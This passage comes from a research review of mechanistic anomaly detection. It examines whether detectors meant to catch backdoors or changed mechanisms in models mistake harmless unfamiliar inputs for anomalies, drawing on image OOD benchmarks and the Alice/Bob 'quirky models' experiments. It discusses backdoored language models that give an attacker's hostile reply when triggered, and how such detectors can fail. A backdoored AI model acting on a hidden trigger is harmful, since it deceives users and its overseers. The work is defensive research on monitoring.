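Image researchers have tested harmless novelty more directly, though their tests don't involve changed mechanisms. Their detectors are usually meant to flag objects outside a classifier's categories. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a setting in which altered pictures of known objects count as normal, so a detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog if dogs are one of the classifier's categories. It argues that leading methods rely too heavily on changes in how a picture looks. A simple statistical model of low-level features could detect such changes almost perfectly.

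Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, measured the effect on classifiers trained on ImageNet by adding corrupted pictures, pictures in other styles and a newly collected set of photographs to the normal test images. For new objects that are hard to spot, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10%. The AUROC of a score based on the classifier's confidence in its top answer fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The method that held up best, which groups categories into a hierarchy, fell from 0.73 to 0.66.

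Some of this drop may not come from false alarms. The classifier's accuracy on the normal images fell from 76% to 54% when the altered pictures were included, so it misclassified nearly half of them. If the classifier mistakes a blurred dog for a sofa, flagging the picture is reasonable.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) scored detectors in both ways. They first counted every picture of a known object as normal. They then counted only the correctly classified ones as normal, so that detectors were also supposed to flag the misclassified ones. Their pictures of new objects came from the same broad source as the classifiers' training images, which kept differences in style small. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 classifiers.

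| Pictures of known objects | Mahalanobis, all normal | Mahalanobis, only correct ones normal | Confidence, all normal | Confidence, only correct ones normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Corrupted | 0.436 | 0.571 | 0.555 | 0.808 |
| Other styles | 0.378 | 0.584 | 0.480 | 0.761 |
| Sketches | 0.307 | 0.510 | 0.464 | 0.768 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranked a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of a new one about 69% of the time. Even with the classifier's mistakes moved to the other group, it did barely better than guessing on sketches. Confidence did much better, but it is unlikely to help with backdoors, since a backdoored model can give the attacker's answer with high confidence.

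Altered pictures might score high only because they are further from the training images than new objects are. To check this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network, trained without labels on other pictures, to measure each picture's distance from the nearest ImageNet image. They then divided the restyled pictures and the new objects into 100 groups each by distance. At similar distances, three newer detectors still reacted more strongly to a known object in a new style than to a new object. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the right answer. One detector rated the original picture as more normal than 99% of the new objects, but the zoomed picture as more normal than only 61.6% of them.

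They also tried the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained on any pictures, so the detectors should have no basis for rating one picture as more anomalous than another, and the AUROC should be 0.5. Instead, the detectors tended to rate blurred pictures as anomalous and noisy ones as normal. Some of what a detector picks up can therefore come from the input rather than from anything the model has learned.

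Even with images, deciding what is new takes judgement. A classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles might have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an unfamiliar example of a known category. To remove such cases, Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing categories by hand and another six checking individual pictures.

### What an adequate test would include

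An adequate test would cover all four combinations of input and mechanism. The table shows how often three idealised detectors would flag each combination, with each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of trusted inputs.

| Detector responds to | Familiar, normal | Unfamiliar, normal | Familiar, changed | Unfamiliar, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Novelty and mechanism | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
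| Mechanism only | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

If the trigger makes an input unfamiliar, a standard backdoor test compares the first column with the last, and all three detectors do equally well. An easy-to-hard AUROC exposes the detector that responds only to novelty, but the second detector can still get a perfect score. Distinguishing the second detector from the third requires the second column.

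Researchers also need to confirm what the model did on each input. Keenan and colleagues scored their language-model detectors only on prompts where the model behaved as expected, giving an ordinary reply without the trigger and the hostile reply with it. A test of benign novelty needs the same check, or it will count the model's real mistakes as false alarms.

The normal and anomalous inputs should be equally unfamiliar. The simplest way to do this is to make the same change to both, such as moving them to the same new subject. A backdoor test could also give some of the normal prompts a tag that the model ignores. Where researchers can't pair inputs like this, they can group them by distance from the trusted set, as Yang and colleagues did. As a check, they could run the detector on a copy of the model from before the second mechanism was trained in. If the detector still separates the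 normal inputs from the anomalous ones, it is responding to differences in the inputs rather than to the mechanism.

Researchers should set the threshold using only trusted examples that they did not use to fit the detector. Suppose they fit a Mahalanobis distance in 500 dimensions to 1,000 examples from a normal distribution. The squared distance will average about 500 for those examples but about 1,000 for new ones from the same distribution, so a threshold based on the original examples would flag nearly every new example.

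Zhang and colleagues do report a false positive rate, but they set the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies, which requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. With thresholds set that way, the false positive rates on unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example are 0% for Detector A and 45% for Detector B. With thresholds set on trusted data, they are 100% and 5%. Keenan and colleagues mention another option, a threshold that adapts to the scores of recent inputs. A test could allow this if the researchers decided in advance how the threshold would adapt.

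Researchers should report false positive rates separately for each kind of novelty, along with the share of anomalies caught at the same threshold. An average over short and long prompts, for example, could have hidden how badly one of Google's probes did on the long ones. Researchers also need enough examples of each kind. If a detector flags none of 300 independent inputs of one kind, they can be 95% confident that its false positive rate for that kind is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 inputs with none flagged.

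Someone other than the detector's designers should choose the kinds of novelty and keep them secret until the detector and its threshold are final. Christiano similarly suggests that in backdoor tests the defender should commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

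## How often detectors confuse the two on quirky models

No published experiment on language models meets all these conditions. The closest is the study of quirky models that Johnston and colleagues presented at a 2025 ICLR workshop. It grew out of two progress updates from EleutherAI, where two of the three researchers worked. Its results show how often detectors rate a harmless but unfamiliar question as more anomalous than one the model should answer by Bob's faulty rule.

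### Questions that are new to the detector

The trusted set contains only questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, and each prompt uses one of four Alice-like names. The test questions come from the hardest quarter and use twelve other Alice-like names or twelve Bob-like ones. Normal test questions are therefore harder than the trusted ones and use new names, but both differences are harmless. Anomalous questions share these differences and also call for Bob's rule.

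This novelty is fairly mild, because Johnston and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on hard questions and on all 32 names, so the test questions were new only to the detector. A subject that was also new to the model might change its activations more. In its first update, EleutherAI reported that activations on hard and easy questions differed clearly on some datasets but not on others.

The experiment also counts any question with an Alice-like name as normal, whatever the model does with it. Some of the hard questions may have been too difficult for the models. In the 2023 study, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct answers to modular additions, which are sums that wrap around at 113. Its AUROC on Alice's hard questions was only 0.60, so those models may often have been guessing, and flagging a guess isn't clearly a false alarm.

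Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset. They stopped training when the loss on held-out questions began to rise, which sometimes happened before the model had learned to answer differently for Bob. Mistral failed to learn the difference on modular addition and book authors, and Llama failed on SciQ, hemispheres and book authors. EleutherAI had earlier dropped the question about regional capitals for the same reason.

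Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded the failed combinations, but most of these still appear in the detailed tables and seem to be included in the averages. For example, the published average for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, 0.741, is exactly the mean of its scores on all ten tasks in the tables, including SciQ and hemispheres.

### What the new names changed

To measure the effect of the names, Johnston and colleagues ran the same detector, which computed the Mahalanobis distance from the model's activations, on Mistral with the original two names and with the larger set. With more names, the detector did better only on modular addition and much worse on many other datasets.

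This supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors relied on the names. With the new names, both kinds of question contain an unfamiliar name, so unfamiliarity no longer helps distinguish them.

The drop in AUROC does not show how many false alarms the new names caused. In the invented example below, Bob's rule adds 1 to a question's anomaly score, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1.645, which 5% of trusted questions exceed.

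| Names and detector | Average score, normal | Average score, anomalous | AUROC | Normal questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, "Bob" adds 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 5% |
| New names, any unfamiliar name adds 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.76 | 91% |
| New names, only the word "Bob" would add 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 5% |

In the second row, the detector mistakes a harmless name for an anomaly, while in the third it has only lost a cue that used to help it. The AUROC falls by the same amount in both cases, and the published results don't show which is closer to what happened.

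### Results by task

With the new names and harder questions, the online detector, which used Mahalanobis distance to judge each question as it arrived, had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The offline detector, which used a quantum entropy score to look for patterns in the whole batch, averaged 0.936 and 0.791. The online detector therefore ranked a normal and an anomalous question in the wrong order about 18% of the time on Mistral and 26% on Llama, compared with about 6% and 21% for the offline detector.

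The Mistral average for the online detector is uncertain because EleutherAI's first update gave a different figure, 0.871, for the same model and score. Johnston and colleagues do not explain the difference.

These averages combine tasks on which detection was nearly perfect with others on which it was close to chance. The table gives AUROCs for each task. "Average" and "best" are taken over all the online detectors in the study, including some based on attribution.

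| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Mistral, offline | Llama, average | Llama, best | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
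| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | – | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Review sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.528 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.415 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

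On arithmetic, the best detectors made almost no ranking errors with either model. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than chance. An operator would probably get performance between the average and the best, because choosing the best detector for a task requires knowing which questions are anomalous.

On Sentiment with Mistral, the offline quantum entropy score reached 0.975, while the best online detector reached 0.760. The activations must therefore contain a usable difference between the two characters that most online scores did not detect.

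However, the two descriptions of the offline test differ. Johnston and colleagues say that the detector was given the unlabelled test questions, while EleutherAI says in its second update that the detector had easy questions from both characters. This matters for benign novelty because the detector could learn what hard but normal questions look like only in the first version.

### When the correct answers changed

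Two of the datasets contain a much larger harmless shift, which the researchers did not intend. In SciQ, more than 99% of easy statements were true and more than 99% of hard ones were false. In the population task, all of Alice's easy statements were true and all her hard ones were false.

The cause was how Mallen and colleagues defined difficulty. In the population task, the model judges whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and smaller cities count as harder. The easiest quarter therefore consists of large cities, where the answer is "yes", and the hardest of small ones, where it is "no". For SciQ, they measured difficulty by how badly older language models did on each question. If those models tended to answer "yes", they would have done better on true statements, so those statements would have counted as easier.

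Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets, SciQ and population, to see how the detectors would perform on them. Both contain a strong form of benign novelty, since Alice almost always says "yes" in the detector's earlier examples, and the detector must now classify her saying "no" as normal. On Mistral, the online detectors averaged 0.524 on SciQ but 0.909 on population, so detection can still work when the answers are completely reversed.

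EleutherAI's first update breaks the Mistral scores down further, by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer.

| Detector on Mistral's activations | SciQ, same answer | SciQ, different answers | Population, same answer | Population, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.519 | 0.419 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance, main directions of variance only | 0.496 | 0.195 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
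| Local outlier factor | 0.520 | 0.296 | 0.980 | 0.997 |

The SciQ scores for different answers are well below 0.5. A simple explanation is that Bob's wrong answers resemble the trusted examples more closely than Alice's correct ones do. Almost all the hard statements are false, so when the characters disagree, Alice should say "no" and Bob "yes", and "yes" is also the answer to nearly every trusted question. The second detector in the table ranked Alice's question as the more anomalous about 80% of the time.

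This is probably the clearest case in these experiments of a detector mistaking benign novelty for a changed mechanism, but the evidence is indirect because EleutherAI did not test whether the answers caused the low scores. A direct test would use a SciQ trusted set with equal numbers of true and false statements.

The same reasoning applies to the population task, where Bob also says "yes" whenever he disagrees with Alice, yet detection there was nearly perfect. The difference between the characters must have outweighed the difference between the answers. In EleutherAI's plots, the characters differed along the direction of greatest variance, which fits this explanation. But detectors on Llama averaged only 0.494 on the same questions. The effect of a harmless shift therefore depends on both its size and how strongly the model distinguishes the two characters internally.

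### Three reasons for a low score

A detector may do badly because harmless novelty looks anomalous, because the model never learned Bob's rule, or because the model learned it but its activations hardly differ between the characters. Only the first cause involves mistaking novelty for a changed mechanism.

To check whether a model had learned the rule, EleutherAI compared the model's loss on each character's answers, using questions where the answers differ. It defined a quirkiness coefficient as

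$$q=\min\big\{\ell(A,b)-\ell(A,a),\;\; \ell(B,a)-\ell(B,b)\big\}$$

Here ℓ(*A*, *b*) is the average loss on Bob's answer when the prompt names Alice, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If *q* is below zero, the model favours the wrong character's answer for at least one of the two names. This was the case for Llama on SciQ, sentence pairs and hemispheres.

Johnston and colleagues instead averaged the two differences, which can give a different result. Suppose a model gives Alice's answer a probability of 90% when the prompt names her, but Bob's answer only 40% when it names him. The two differences are about 2.2 and −0.4. The minimum is negative, so by EleutherAI's measure the model has not learned the rule, but the average is positive, at 0.9. Llama leaned towards the truth in this way when the prompt named Bob. The published lists of failures are also inconsistent, since Johnston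 and colleagues include sentence pairs among Llama's failures in one passage and omit them in another.

Excluding the three tasks that Llama did not learn (SciQ, hemispheres and sentence pairs) raises the Mahalanobis distance's average on Llama from 0.741 to 0.857 and the quantum entropy score's from 0.791 to 0.904. But five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. On the other two, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.491 for population and 0.541 for sentiment, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule.

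Alice's and Bob's activations were less separated in Llama than in Mistral, and this separation predicted the detection scores well. Llama's answers were also less confident on the non-arithmetic tasks. But an operator could not easily have predicted the separation from the model's answers, because the variance of the model's output scores, which they can measure without examples of Bob, accounted for only about 21% of the variation in separation between tasks.

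Weak separation between the characters seems to explain the sentiment results on Mistral. EleutherAI's plots showed no gap between the characters or between easy and hard questions, so benign novelty is an unlikely cause. However, the plots cover only a few directions and could have missed a smaller shift.

The table gives the most likely reason for each set of low scores.

| Model and task | Did the model learn Bob's rule? | Other evidence | Likely reason |
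|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on SciQ, hemispheres and sentence pairs | No, by EleutherAI's measure | It favoured the wrong character's answer for at least one name | Unlearned rule |
| Mistral on sentiment | Yes | The plots show no gap between easy and hard questions or between characters | Weak separation |
| Mistral on SciQ | Yes | The answers reversed, and Bob's wrong answers looked more normal than Alice's | Benign novelty |
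| Llama on population | Yes | The answers reversed, but Mistral's detectors did well on the same questions | Weak separation, possibly made worse by novelty |

Researchers can tell fairly well from a model's answers when it hasn't learned the rule. The other two reasons are much harder to tell apart with the available data. The separation measure compares Alice's and Bob's hard questions and leaves out the trusted set, so it doesn't measure how far the harmless shift moved the activations. EleutherAI plotted that shift for two tasks but did not publish a measure of it for the rest.

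The two reasons can also combine. Suppose hard questions raise every anomaly score by 0 to 4 points, depending on the question. If Bob's rule adds 10 points, the detector still ranks all of Bob's questions above all of Alice's, but if it adds only 1, many of Alice's questions will score higher than some of Bob's. The same novelty therefore causes ranking errors only when the two characters are weakly separated.

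### What the detectors respond to

On average, the detectors did not do much better on questions that Alice and Bob answer differently, though they should have if they were reacting to wrong answers. For the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.828 when the answers were the same and 0.790 when they differed. On Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. For the quantum entropy score on Mistral, they were 0.926 and 0.964.

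The detectors may be working as intended, since the model may apply Bob's rule even when it happens to give the right answer, and a mechanistic detector is supposed to flag that. But the model may also represent what kind of name the prompt contains, and the detectors may be reacting only to that. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a Bob-like name always comes with Bob's rule.

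The modular addition task on Mistral comes closest to separating the two. Mistral's answers hardly changed with the name, yet the local outlier factor scored 0.999 and quantum entropy scored 1.000. None of the test names appeared in the trusted set, so the detectors were not just matching trusted names. They may have detected the model's internal distinction between the two groups of names, in which case a perfect score here reflects a harmless difference. Alternatively, the model may have computed Bob's answer and then not used it, which would be a changed mechanism with no visible effect.

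The activation-based scores probably do not provide independent evidence on this question. Johnston and colleagues concluded that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions, based on correlations such as the 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new features. That correlation mostly reflects that both methods succeed on arithmetic and fail elsewhere. In the paper's tables for Llama, their combined scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all ten tasks, but only about 0.5 across the five non-arithmetic ones. Both methods score close to 0.5 on most of those five, so the remaining differences may be largely noise.

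EleutherAI obtained a similar result with a normalising flow trained on the original Llama model. A normalising flow is a network that reversibly transforms activations so that they follow a simple known distribution. Mahalanobis distances computed from the transformed activations gave scores close to those from the raw activations on every dataset. Scoring each question by its probability under the simple distribution worked much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.581. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved all the activations away from those the flow was trained on. In that case, both Alice's and Bob's questions would have looked improbable.

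One detector in the study did not use the trusted set. It used a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, so the difference between easy and hard questions could not affect it in the same way. It was still not a good detector overall. On Mistral, it scored 0.912 on population and 0.842 on hemispheres, but only 0.408 on addition, and it averaged 0.642.

### The missing false positive rate

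Neither Johnston and colleagues nor EleutherAI reports a false positive rate at a fixed threshold, so even the near-perfect AUROCs on arithmetic do not show how many harmless questions would score above a threshold set on easy ones.

The table gives a rough calculation of what the local outlier factor's AUROCs on Mistral could mean in practice. It assumes that the anomaly scores of Alice's and Bob's hard questions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that an operator somehow finds the threshold that catches 90% of Bob's.

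| Task | AUROC | Alice's hard questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| City population | 0.987 | about 3% |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | about 44% |
| Review sentiment | 0.658 | about 76% |

The real distributions may differ, and finding this threshold would require labelled examples of Bob's questions. A threshold set on trusted data could give much higher or lower rates.

EleutherAI had the data to measure false alarms. Its first update describes a separate set of easy questions with the same four Alice-like names as the trusted set, which could have been used to set a threshold. Researchers could also change the names and the difficulty separately to see which causes more false alarms. The published tables contain no such results.

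Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment since. The 2026 test by Keenan and colleagues didn't include harder questions or new names. When they mapped the questions by how the model's losses on them moved together, the questions grouped first by whether the answer was "True" or "False" and then by character. This suggests that a change in the usual answer, as in SciQ, might also affect their method, although their offline detector includes a step meant to reduce the influence of shared answers.

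EleutherAI gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority after the Llama results. It had concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.
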